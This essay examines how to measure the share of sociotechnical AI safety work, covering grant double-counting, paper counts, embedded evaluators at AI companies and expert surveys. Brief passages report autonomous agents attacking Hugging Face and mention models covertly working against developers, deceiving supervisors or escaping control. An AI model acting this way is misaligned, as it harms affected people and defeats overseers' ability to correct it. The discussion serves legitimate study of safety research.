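Safety money often passes through several organisations. For example, a donor might give to a fund, which gives to a training organisation, which makes small grants to individuals. If all three publish their grants, adding up the grants can count the same dollar three times.

A better method is to record the original donor, any intermediary and the final recipient of each grant. The analyst can then calculate:

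unique total = all recorded grants − money received from a listed funder and granted again

To avoid counting money twice, an analyst should subtract only the part of a grant that an intermediary passes on. Suppose a funder gives away $100 million, including $8 million directly to sociotechnical projects and $10 million to a training organisation. The organisation spends $6 million on its courses and passes $4 million to other sociotechnical projects. The correct share is (8 + 4) ÷ 100, or 12%. An analyst who labels the whole $10 million sociotechnical and then adds the $4 million again would get (8 + 10 + 4) ÷ (100 + 4), or 21%.

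The analyst should subtract regranted money award by award, because an intermediary may receive money in one year and pass it on in the next. If the records don't allow this, the analyst can publish two totals, one assuming no overlap and one assuming the most overlap possible.

Manifund acknowledges that some money appears in more than one row of its table, but thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture. That is right for the $1.85 billion total, but double counting matters more for a small funder or category. For example, up to $2.77 million (39%) of the $7.05 million donated through Manifund's own platform in the first ten months of 2026 came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has its own row.

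Pooled programmes cause the same problem. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund both appear in Manifund's table and both contribute to the Alignment Project. Apart from OpenAI's £5.6 million, the partners' individual contributions don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't subtract the overlap exactly. It is safer to count such a programme once, under the organisation that runs it, and to state how large the overlap with other rows could be.

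Funders can also announce the same money more than once. Humanity AI's $10 million open call in September used the $10 million it had set aside in May, and that money is part of the $500 million pledge. Adding MacArthur's own grants under the initiative to that pledge would count them twice.

Two funders can share a donor without their money overlapping. Moskovitz's $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and his money for Coefficient Giving are separate gifts, so both belong in the total. They should be grouped as one source only to measure how much the field depends on one donor.

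## Research and practice that paper counts leave out

Paper counts, like public grant databases, are incomplete. Some safety research appears only in reports and blog posts, some appears in journals that machine-learning searches don't cover, and some is never shared outside the company that did it. Paper counts also leave out safety work that isn't research, such as checking whether a company follows its own rules. Including the missing work could raise or lower the sociotechnical share, because several of these gaps also leave out model-centred work.

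### Reports and forum posts

Grey literature is material published outside journals and conferences, such as blog posts, policy papers and system cards. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of the research group Arb, includes some of it. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team searched a large preprint server for the phrases "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", and collected the papers of about 120 safety researchers. It also collected every post on the Alignment Forum and every LessWrong post about AI. The team gathered about 3,300 candidate links and published a list of about 800, covering the year to 30 November 2025.

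The reviewers sorted this work into research agendas, six of which cover groups of AI systems or the institutions and cultures around them, rather than a single model.

| Systems-level agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting AI to roles in human practices and institutions | 8 | 5 |
| Basing AI's values on civic rules | 8 | 5–10 |
| Theory for several interacting AIs | 12 | 10 |
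| Tools for several interacting AIs | 12 | 10–15 |
| Whose values AI should follow | 9 | 5–15 |
| Treating institutions, markets and cultures as things to align | 13 | 5–10 |
| Sum of rows | 62 | 40–65 |

These six agendas account for 62 of the 772 outputs listed across all agendas, or about 8%. At least three of the 62 appear under two agendas, and the staff estimates may count some people twice. For comparison, the review estimates that 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding, a single technique for breaking a model's internal numbers into understandable parts.

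The 8% does not measure the share of sociotechnical work. The six agendas include a game-theory paper about programs that simulate one another, which would not meet the criteria in the codebook proposed earlier. They also include a qualitative study of how people decide who should receive a kidney, and a research agenda for sociotechnical approaches to AI safety. Some sociotechnical work is listed elsewhere, such as a study of how AI tools affect experienced software developers' productivity, which is under capability tests.

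The reviewers also left out policy, misuse, standards and society's resilience to AI, because they wanted to cover technical work. They admit that even their coverage of technical work is mostly of "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody could already write a paper about. They tried to include vaguer, early-stage work but say they generally failed.

Including forum posts doesn't necessarily raise the sociotechnical share. The review lists 65 outputs under theory, much of it mathematics and philosophy about idealised agents, and these would increase the total without increasing the sociotechnical count. System cards probably lower the share as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mainly describes three new models' capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and the safeguards the company built for them. Reports from governments and policy institutes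 should raise the share, since they often propose rules and name the body that would enforce them. Adding only one of these kinds of grey literature will shift the result in a predictable direction.

Some company documents contain evidence about people that appears in no paper. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of its staff to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found the survey weak because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of other evidence, but thought the report did not establish it.

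"Unclear" seems the right label for the survey. To learn what the model could do, Anthropic asked its staff about their use of it, and the codebook excludes work in which people only rate a system. But a reader could argue that the survey studied how an organisation uses AI.

### Other fields and other languages

Paper counts are most likely to miss sociotechnical work when it appears in the journals and conferences of other fields. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how people use and misuse software, legal scholars study liability and regulation, and social scientists study workplaces and schools. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences did not include CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

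Safety engineering journals publish studies of how organisations cause accidents, but also methods for proving that a component, such as a car's vision software, works reliably. It would therefore be a mistake to count the whole field as sociotechnical.

Authors in these fields rarely use AI safety vocabulary and may not regard themselves as safety researchers. A commenter on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* described their work on collective intelligence as "not really 'technical AI safety'", although it addressed recognised problems, including the danger that somebody else deploys an unsafe system first. A list that starts from 120 known safety researchers will miss many such people.

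A missing abstract makes a paper harder to find. Ewald et al. (2022) examined 265 references that were in the databases but that searches had missed, and 30% of them had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references that the searches found. Book chapters and policy reports often lack abstracts, so a language model that labels abstracts would have to classify them by title alone.

Anyone who adds these journals has to apply the same definition of safety to them as to the conferences. A law article on who owns AI-generated images is about an institution, but it may have nothing to do with preventing harm. A fair method would be to have people classify a random sample of AI articles from each field using the same codebook.

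Work in other languages probably leans the same way, though the evidence is thin. The counts described so far relied on English search terms or on conferences that publish in English. A Japanese engineer with a new training method has good reason to publish in English to reach readers worldwide, while a study of how Japanese care homes use chatbots may matter most to people who run care homes in Japan. Translating the search terms isn't enough to count this work accurately, because the words don't always match. The usual Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so a search for it would bring in a lot of work on protecting computers from attack, much of it model-centred.

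### Research that companies keep internal

Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for companies' unpublished research by considering their incentives. Anthropic has since said, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons apply most obviously to model-centred work.

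Paper counts can also miss evidence about an organisation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. A paper count would include the report but not the internal work behind it.

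Sometimes a company can block publication of even the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under earlier terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions. If it had blocked the review, nobody compiling a list of safety publications would have known that anything was missing.

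Published work doesn't show whether companies withhold more training methods or more unflattering studies of their users, so we can't tell whether paper counts overstate or understate the share of sociotechnical work.

### Evaluators inside companies

METR could see Anthropic's internal evidence because companies have started letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

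There is a good argument for calling this sociotechnical work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. For instance, testing the finished model would not reveal whether a company monitors every place where it uses the model, or whether it responds well to a monitor's alarms.

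But most of the evaluators' first tasks at OpenAI concern models. The table uses Transluce's announcement and the descriptions from the organisations involved that are quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The labels follow the codebook.

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Mostly model-centred |
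| Goodfire | Models' internals, to monitor and correct training | Model-centred |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run and, under a preliminary agreement, the company's monitoring | Model-centred, though the monitoring study could count if it covers how staff respond |
| Transluce | How well the company's own alignment tests detect faults such as deception | Unclear |

The terms also make it difficult to study the organisation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what employees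 tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the organisation can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results.

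Critics doubt that such arrangements can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Even if these criticisms are right, the label still applies, because it depends on whether the arrangement is an institution and not on how well it works.

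### Whether practice belongs in the numerator

Sociotechnical work includes practice as well as research, so placing evaluators inside a company can count even if they write only about models. The placement changes who can see the company's evidence and who can contradict its claims. It is best recorded as sociotechnical practice, separately from the evaluators' reports, because a report such as Goodfire's analysis of a model's internals is model-centred research.

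Incident reporting needs to be classified with the same care. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation into why nobody at OpenAI stopped them would clearly be sociotechnical, but one into what in their training led to the attack might not be. A public incident database would count as sociotechnical whatever caused the incidents in it, because it changes how organisations learn from failures.

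It is also unclear whether studies of real use are safety work at all. Anthropic's Economic Index uses conversations with the company's chatbot to show which kinds of work people use it for. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports promising gains for students who used tools such as a study mode, and discusses how to measure AI's effect on learning over a longer period than one exam. Both projects study people using AI, so they would easily pass the object test. But a company might do such research mainly to understand its market or promote its product. A study belongs in a safety count if it looks for harm, such as students losing the ability to work alone, or if somebody uses it to prevent harm. Otherwise it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

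Counting practice only for sociotechnical work would be unfair to model-centred work. Engineers also run safety tests before each release, repair filters and retrain models that misbehave, usually without publishing anything. Suppose a count has 100 papers, 10 of them sociotechnical. Adding 12 organisational projects, such as incident databases and audits, raises the sociotechnical share from 10% to 22 ÷ 112, or 20%. Adding 40 routine testing and repair projects as well lowers it to 22 ÷ 152, or 14%.

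Even the 14% figure gives a single paper the same weight as an incident database that employs a team for years. It makes more sense to report practice separately, as a share of staff time or money, alongside the share of papers. Nobody appears to have the data to do this yet.

### Estimating what two lists missed

The overlap between two lists of published work gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked. Spoor and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied the method to literature searches.

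Suppose one team lists 120 safety publications, another independently lists 90, and 30 appear on both. The first list contains 30 of the second team's 90 items, or one-third. If the second list is a fair sample of everything, the first list should also contain about one-third of everything, so the total is three times 120:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ items on both = 120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360

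The two teams found 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different items, so an estimated 180 are missing. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and a standard 95% range for the total number of items, found and missing, would be roughly 270 to 440.

Medical researchers use capture-recapture to judge how complete a review is. In *Capture recapture method for assessing publication bias*, a team looked for studies of booster doses of hepatitis B vaccine in databases, in reference lists, and through conferences and direct contact with experts and manufacturers. The team used the overlaps between these sources to estimate that its search was 87% complete and had missed about five studies.

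The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an item more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true of lists of AI safety work, because their compilers read the same newsletters, follow the same researchers and borrow from one another. Strauss and colleagues, for example, borrowed from Delaney and colleagues.

Suppose the true total is 360 publications, 60 well known and 300 obscure. The first team finds 50 of the well-known publications and 70 of the obscure ones, and the second finds 48 and 42.

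| | True number | First list | Second list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 60 | 50 | 48 | 40 |
| Obscure | 300 | 70 | 42 | 10 |
| Total | 360 | 120 | 90 | 50 |

The lists are the same length as before but now share 50 items, so the estimate is 120 × 90 ÷ 50, or 216. The teams have seen 160 items and would conclude that they had missed only 56, when they had missed 200. Most of the missing items are obscure. If sociotechnical papers tend to be obscure among safety researchers, the method will underestimate how much there is of the work that critics think is missing.

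Lists that cover different specialities cause the opposite error. A list from machine-learning conferences and a list from law journals might share almost no entries, which would make the estimated total far too high. With three or more lists, a statistician can allow for some of these connections between lists, as the hepatitis team did with its three sources.

To correct the sociotechnical share, an analyst has to estimate each kind of work separately, and the numbers quickly get very small. Suppose that, among the 180 items in the first example, the two lists contain 15 and 12 sociotechnical items, with 2 in common. The estimate for sociotechnical work is then 15 × 12 ÷ 2, or 90. The lists also contain 105 and 78 other items, with 28 in common, which gives an estimate of about 293. The sociotechnical share rises from 14% of the items seen (25 of 180) to about 24% of the estimated total.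 But if the lists had shared three sociotechnical items instead of two, the sociotechnical estimate would be 60 and the share only 17%.

The method also can't estimate work that had no chance of appearing on either list. If two teams search only in English, the overlap between their lists can't show how much research exists in Chinese. Similarly, comparing public lists can't show how much research a company has kept private.

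## Judging whether the share is too small

Whether 5% or 15% is too little depends on the right figure. There are at least four ways to set it: by the harm AI has already caused, by the harm it may cause in future, by what an additional dollar or researcher would achieve, or by what experts think is most important. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same field.

### Recorded harm

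One approach is to compare the share with the harm recorded so far. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues for basing regulation on failures observable today, partly because the institutions this would create would also help against later dangers. The same reasoning could apply to research. If poor supervision and missing rules caused most of the harm so far, a field that devoted 5% of its papers to them would look badly out of balance.

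Many incidents have several causes. When a chatbot drafts a letter with an invented drug dose and a busy doctor signs it, an investigator could blame the model, the doctor or the hospital that gave no guidance. Suppose a database has 100 incidents: 20 in which only the model failed, 30 in which only people or organisations failed, and 50 in which both did. The share of incidents that calls for sociotechnical research is then between 30% and 80%, depending on how the analyst counts the mixed cases.

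The record also omits disasters that haven't happened. In a March 2025 LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper compares AI to nuclear technology. He argues that engineers have largely solved the problem of making nuclear technology do what its users want, and that the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a research budget based on deaths since then would include almost nothing for work on that danger. Critics who want more research on institutions therefore have reason to be wary of this standard.

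### Expected future harm

An analyst could instead list the ways AI might cause harm and multiply the probability of each by its severity. Suppose institutional failures will certainly cause 50 units of harm, while a model that escapes its developers' control would cause 1,000. If the chance of an escape is 2%, its expected harm is 20 units, and institutional failures account for 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, of the total expected harm. If the chance is 10%, they account for 50 ÷ 150, or 33%.

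AI experts disagree widely about such probabilities, and averaging their opinions may not help much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) surveyed 111 of them and found that most were unfamiliar with basic ideas in safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

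A high estimate of the probability of catastrophe also doesn't settle which research would prevent it. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to a technical audience, Krueger (2023) pointed out that safety is expensive and benefits everybody, so a developer has too little incentive to pay for it, even when the danger is human extinction. Someone who expects extinction could therefore want more research on competition between companies, while someone who worries about unfair loans could want better algorithms. In an earlier post, Casper objected to treating work on existential safety as separate from work on nearer-term problems.

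### The next dollar or researcher

A funder mainly needs to know what an extra grant would change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for scrutiny of the opportunity costs of technical approaches, meaning the good the same resources could have done elsewhere. Suppose a funder has $40 million to spend, and each successive $10 million prevents the following amounts of harm.

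| Type of work | First $10 million | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-centred | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Sociotechnical | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The funder prevents the most harm, 290 units, by giving $30 million to model-centred work and $10 million to sociotechnical work. Spending nothing on sociotechnical work would prevent 280 units, and an even split would prevent 250. The best share for sociotechnical work is therefore 25%, but it would be zero if the first $10 million of that work prevented only 30 units.

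Nobody has these figures for AI safety. Far more researchers applied for the UK's systemic safety grants than received them, but that doesn't show what the rejected projects would have achieved. The example also assumes that the two kinds of work don't affect each other. If a monitoring tool is useless until a company appoints someone to respond to its alarms, a little money spent on the company's procedures could make the tool much more valuable.

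The right share of money may also differ from the right share of people. A commenter on Casper's post works on technical safety because that is their comparative advantage, but gives almost all their donations to AI governance. A headcount would include this person as a technical researcher but leave out their donations.

### What experts ranked, and what they couldn't

A survey of researchers might seem to avoid these calculations by asking for their priorities directly. For O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, that meant rating 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

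- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million or so over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

The team multiplied the two averages to score each area out of 25. The survey therefore also gives evidence about future harm and the effect of additional funding, but only for the areas it listed.

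Between December 2024 and March 2025, the team invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part, about one in ten. Respondents rated only areas they knew and gave 546 assessments, about five per area. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science and 7% in policy.

The table shows the top five areas and some of those closest to sociotechnical work. The ranks are out of 76 because the team left out 29 areas with too few ratings.

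| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
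| 7 | Measuring how several agents behave together | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 |
| 18 | Network effects among agents, for example in finance or energy grids | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 |
| 57 | Human–AI interaction and collaboration | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 |

Systems-level research ranked high when the system consisted of AI agents, with all six multi-agent areas in the top 18. But much of that research involves only programs, not people. Human–AI interaction, the area that would best fit a study of doctors using a chatbot, ranked 57th, though at most five people rated it.

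O'Brien and colleagues "intentionally omitted" investigations of sociotechnical factors, along with broader governance and policy, from their survey, so the low rank doesn't show that experts consider sociotechnical work unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to compare technical interventions with one another and suggested that future surveys cover the omitted topics.

The list also included 20 neighbouring areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, but each received too few ratings to be ranked. Among them were auditing, preventing the concentration of power, and fair participation in developing AI. Their lack of a rank doesn't mean they were rated low. The team had recruited mainly researchers whose papers illustrated the areas, and thought the high proportion of machine-learning academics might have skewed responses away from subjects such as privacy and fairness.

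Even the published ranks could change with one more response. The top area's perfect score for importance came from three people, and a fourth who gave it a 3 would have moved it from first place into a tie for fourth. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, so each area had a different set of raters, who may have favoured their own research.

The survey is more useful for showing that an important problem can be a poor use of a small grant. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Reforming a hospital or a regulator could also be important but hard to make progress on. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier expert surveys covered either governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety, so it seems nobody has yet asked experts to rank technical and sociotechnical work on the same scale.

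### The argument from whole systems

The best argument that the share is too small doesn't depend on a ranking. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the system safety tradition to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. That report concluded that no existing method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs from general-purpose models. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, argues that better methods of the same kind would not be enough:

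1. Safety is a property of a whole system in use. The system includes the model and its software, but also operators, the people affected and the rules they work under. Accidents can arise from the way these interact.
2. Reliability can be a property of one component. Researchers can measure how consistently a model gives acceptable outputs without studying the place where people will use it.
3. A reliable component doesn't guarantee safety. In the hands of someone who wants to marginalise a group, accurate facial recognition makes the harm worse.
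4. A system can be safe even with an unreliable component. Weather models used in aviation make mistakes, but live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.
5. Designers must therefore begin with a particular use, decide what must not happen there, and work out what this requires of each component, including the model.

Developers of general-purpose models usually build the model first, then add training with human feedback or filters to improve its outputs. Dobbe accepts that this may make the model more reliable, but says it can't support a claim of safety when nobody has specified the model's use. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms and that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models or other solutions.

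Engineers and researchers in other settings have drawn similar conclusions. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that, after a safety design workshop at MIT, Jeffrey Snover argued that people should stop waiting for AI to be safe and start building safe systems. The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of cars, which killed women at much higher rates because technical experts designed them using wrong assumptions about male and female bodies.

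Dobbe's argument is a convincing reason to collect evidence about how people use AI systems. If safety depends on use, somebody has to study use before calling a system safe, and a field in which about 1% of papers have data from participants can rarely do that. But the argument doesn't establish what share of the work should be sociotechnical, since narrower technical work is also needed. Aircraft makers need specialists who study only engine parts, and pilots can rely on an imperfect forecast partly because somebody has measured its errors.

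The aviation example also depends on people being able to notice and correct mistakes. A weather model doesn't hide its errors from the pilot. If an AI system could mislead its supervisors, or act too fast for them to intervene, the protections around it would depend much more on how the system itself behaved.

A higher share might not satisfy Dobbe either. He objects to separating technical from social questions, as the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did by giving them to different working groups. The share would rise if social scientists published twice as many studies, even if engineers ignored them and designed systems that were no safer.

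### Who defines safety

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised a different objection in the journal *Science*, asking on whose terms people define AI safety. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes their argument that, without checks, people use advanced technologies to gain money and power in ways that damage democracy, justice and human rights. On this view, AI safety must include reducing those dangers. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that he and Nelson called for more research on AI within the wider systems it belongs to.

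This objection applies even to research that mentions social values. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) identified 32 papers that treat alignment mainly as a matter of safety constraints. Their social content was typically lists of harmful requests, rules for when a model should refuse, and ways of scoring its answers. Researchers often took these standards from existing datasets without checking whether they suited another population or use.

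Asking people outside an AI company can change the standards set for its models. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a project in which about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for an Anthropic model and could propose their own. Their list differed significantly from the company's. A model trained on their list performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias on one benchmark. Google DeepMind researchers also ended up with different rules after holding focus groups with people from marginalised groups in the United States. Some workshop participants questioned whether a study run by a leading AI developer could make such rules legitimate.

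Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used a mathematical result to argue for wider participation. He and Simon Zhuang showed that, under certain assumptions, if a machine optimises a measure that includes only some of the things a person cares about, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person. This happens because the machine keeps sacrificing whatever the measure omits. Hadfield-Menell then applied the result to a group of people who each care about one thing, arguing that a recommender system that ignored one person's concern would eventually make that person worse off.

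The proof assumes that the things people value are independent. Valenzuela and Harding note that its conclusion may not hold if improving one of these things also improves another. Still, the proof gives technical researchers a reason, in their own terms, to ask whom a system's objective leaves out.

### The case for dividing the labour

Defenders of technical research can accept much of this and still think the present balance is reasonable. Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, replied to Casper that technical and institutional solutions are both necessary. He wrote that anyone who agrees should be "cheering on the people working on technical alignment" while encouraging others to work on the non-technical problems. He rejected the idea that more of one kind of work must mean less of the other.

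Another reply on Byrnes's side compares AI with research on dangerous viruses. Some laboratories use inadequate precautions even though better ones exist, but that doesn't make inventing them a waste of time. One group can develop safe equipment and another can persuade laboratories to use it, though the second group can't do its work until the equipment exists. A third group can argue that some experiments shouldn't happen at all.

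Casper agrees that safe AI systems are worth having, but thinks current alignment methods are probably good enough. He also argues that improving them further could speed up AI development and make misuse more harmful. If he is right, more funding for technical alignment research may do little good or even some harm. If Byrnes is right that future systems will be much harder to align, technical research could be the bottleneck.

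Another commenter argues that AI systems much more capable than people would transform institutions within a few decades, making most of today's institutional problems obsolete. Casper thinks normal institutions are unlikely to lose control in this way. Someone who shares the commenter's forecast has less reason to fund research on present-day regulators, though the institutions that govern the transition would still matter.

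Some people outside technical research also defend specialisation. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently", and that preventing extinction and ensuring fair bank loans need different names. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, also wanted people to name their specific concerns. Albergotti adds that a workplace safety agency would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers and cut carbon emissions. Nelson replied that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had defined the field broadly from the start, and that the UK's institute had tried to narrow it.

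Researchers in other fields also study AI's effects on people, for example at the ethics conferences, and funders such as Humanity AI support that work. A low share within AI safety therefore doesn't prove that society neglects the subject. But this division of labour works only if the results reach the people who need them. Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold data that outside researchers would need.

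Some institutional problems also need technical research. Krueger noted that keeping a person involved in an AI system's decisions may become very difficult and expensive. Better monitoring tools could reduce that cost, and monitoring agents ranked fourth in the expert survey. But respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey worried that monitoring overlaps with surveillance, and they wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control. Even with better tools, someone has to decide who may use them.

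### From a low share to solutionism

A low share can't by itself show that researchers have fallen into the solutionism trap Selbst and colleagues described, because it measures what they produce, not whether they think technology is enough. Specialists who all wanted stronger institutions could publish the same papers as specialists who believed institutions didn't matter.

A small share of sociotechnical work can be weak evidence that a field consists of solutionists rather than specialists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone considers the two equally likely, and that a count would find a share below 5% in 90% of solutionist fields and 60% of specialist fields. Finding such a share would raise the probability of solutionism only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

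Casper based his charge of "technosolutionism" on other grounds, arguing that people trained to solve well-defined technical problems naturally see safety as one, and that AI companies benefit when the public fears the technology more than it fears the companies. Byrnes replied that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competition all the time, and asked whom Casper had in mind. Casper said he was concerned with actions, and that he meant most people working on scalable alignment, interpretability and deception. A further comment called this circular because it defines the community by its technical work and then uses that work as evidence of what the community believes.

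Krueger's talk supports Byrnes, since he told his audience that AI safety is "not purely a technical problem". But a few public statements can't represent a field, and people may say that institutions matter without letting it affect their plans. A group could also neglect institutions even if none of its members thought technical work was enough, because each might assume that someone else was handling the rest. A funder might fix that coordination failure without changing anyone's mind.

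Better evidence would start with researchers' stated theories of impact, the steps by which they expect their results to reduce harm. An analyst could read a sample of papers and grant applications and record whether the authors identify anyone else who would have to act. The expert survey would pass this test because its authors wrote that the world needs both technical and governance approaches, even though they deliberately excluded sociotechnical research from their list.

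Researchers could also ask more direct questions in surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* covered familiarity with safety ideas, and only 9% of its respondents, about ten people, were AI safety specialists. It would be more relevant to ask respondents how much risk would remain if their own line of research succeeded completely, and who would have to deal with it. An answer of "very little, and nobody" would be better evidence of solutionism than never having written about settings such as hospitals.

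Data on rejected grant proposals would help show whether a small sociotechnical share reflects a funder's preferences or a shortage of applicants. Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals and approves 40, and two of those 40 (5%) are sociotechnical. If 10 of the 200 proposals were sociotechnical, the funder approved 20% of both sociotechnical and other proposals. If 80 were sociotechnical, it approved 2.5% of them, compared with 32% of the others. An analyst would still need to compare the quality of the proposals and check whether the funder's call had discouraged sociotechnical researchers from applying.

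Citations could show whether technical researchers use work on institutions, but only if somebody reads how each paper uses the work it cites. A paper might cite a study of nurses only because its introduction mentions hospitals, or it might use the study to limit a monitor's alarms to the number that nurses could handle. If technical papers regularly used findings in the second way, even a small body of sociotechnical research could greatly influence the field.
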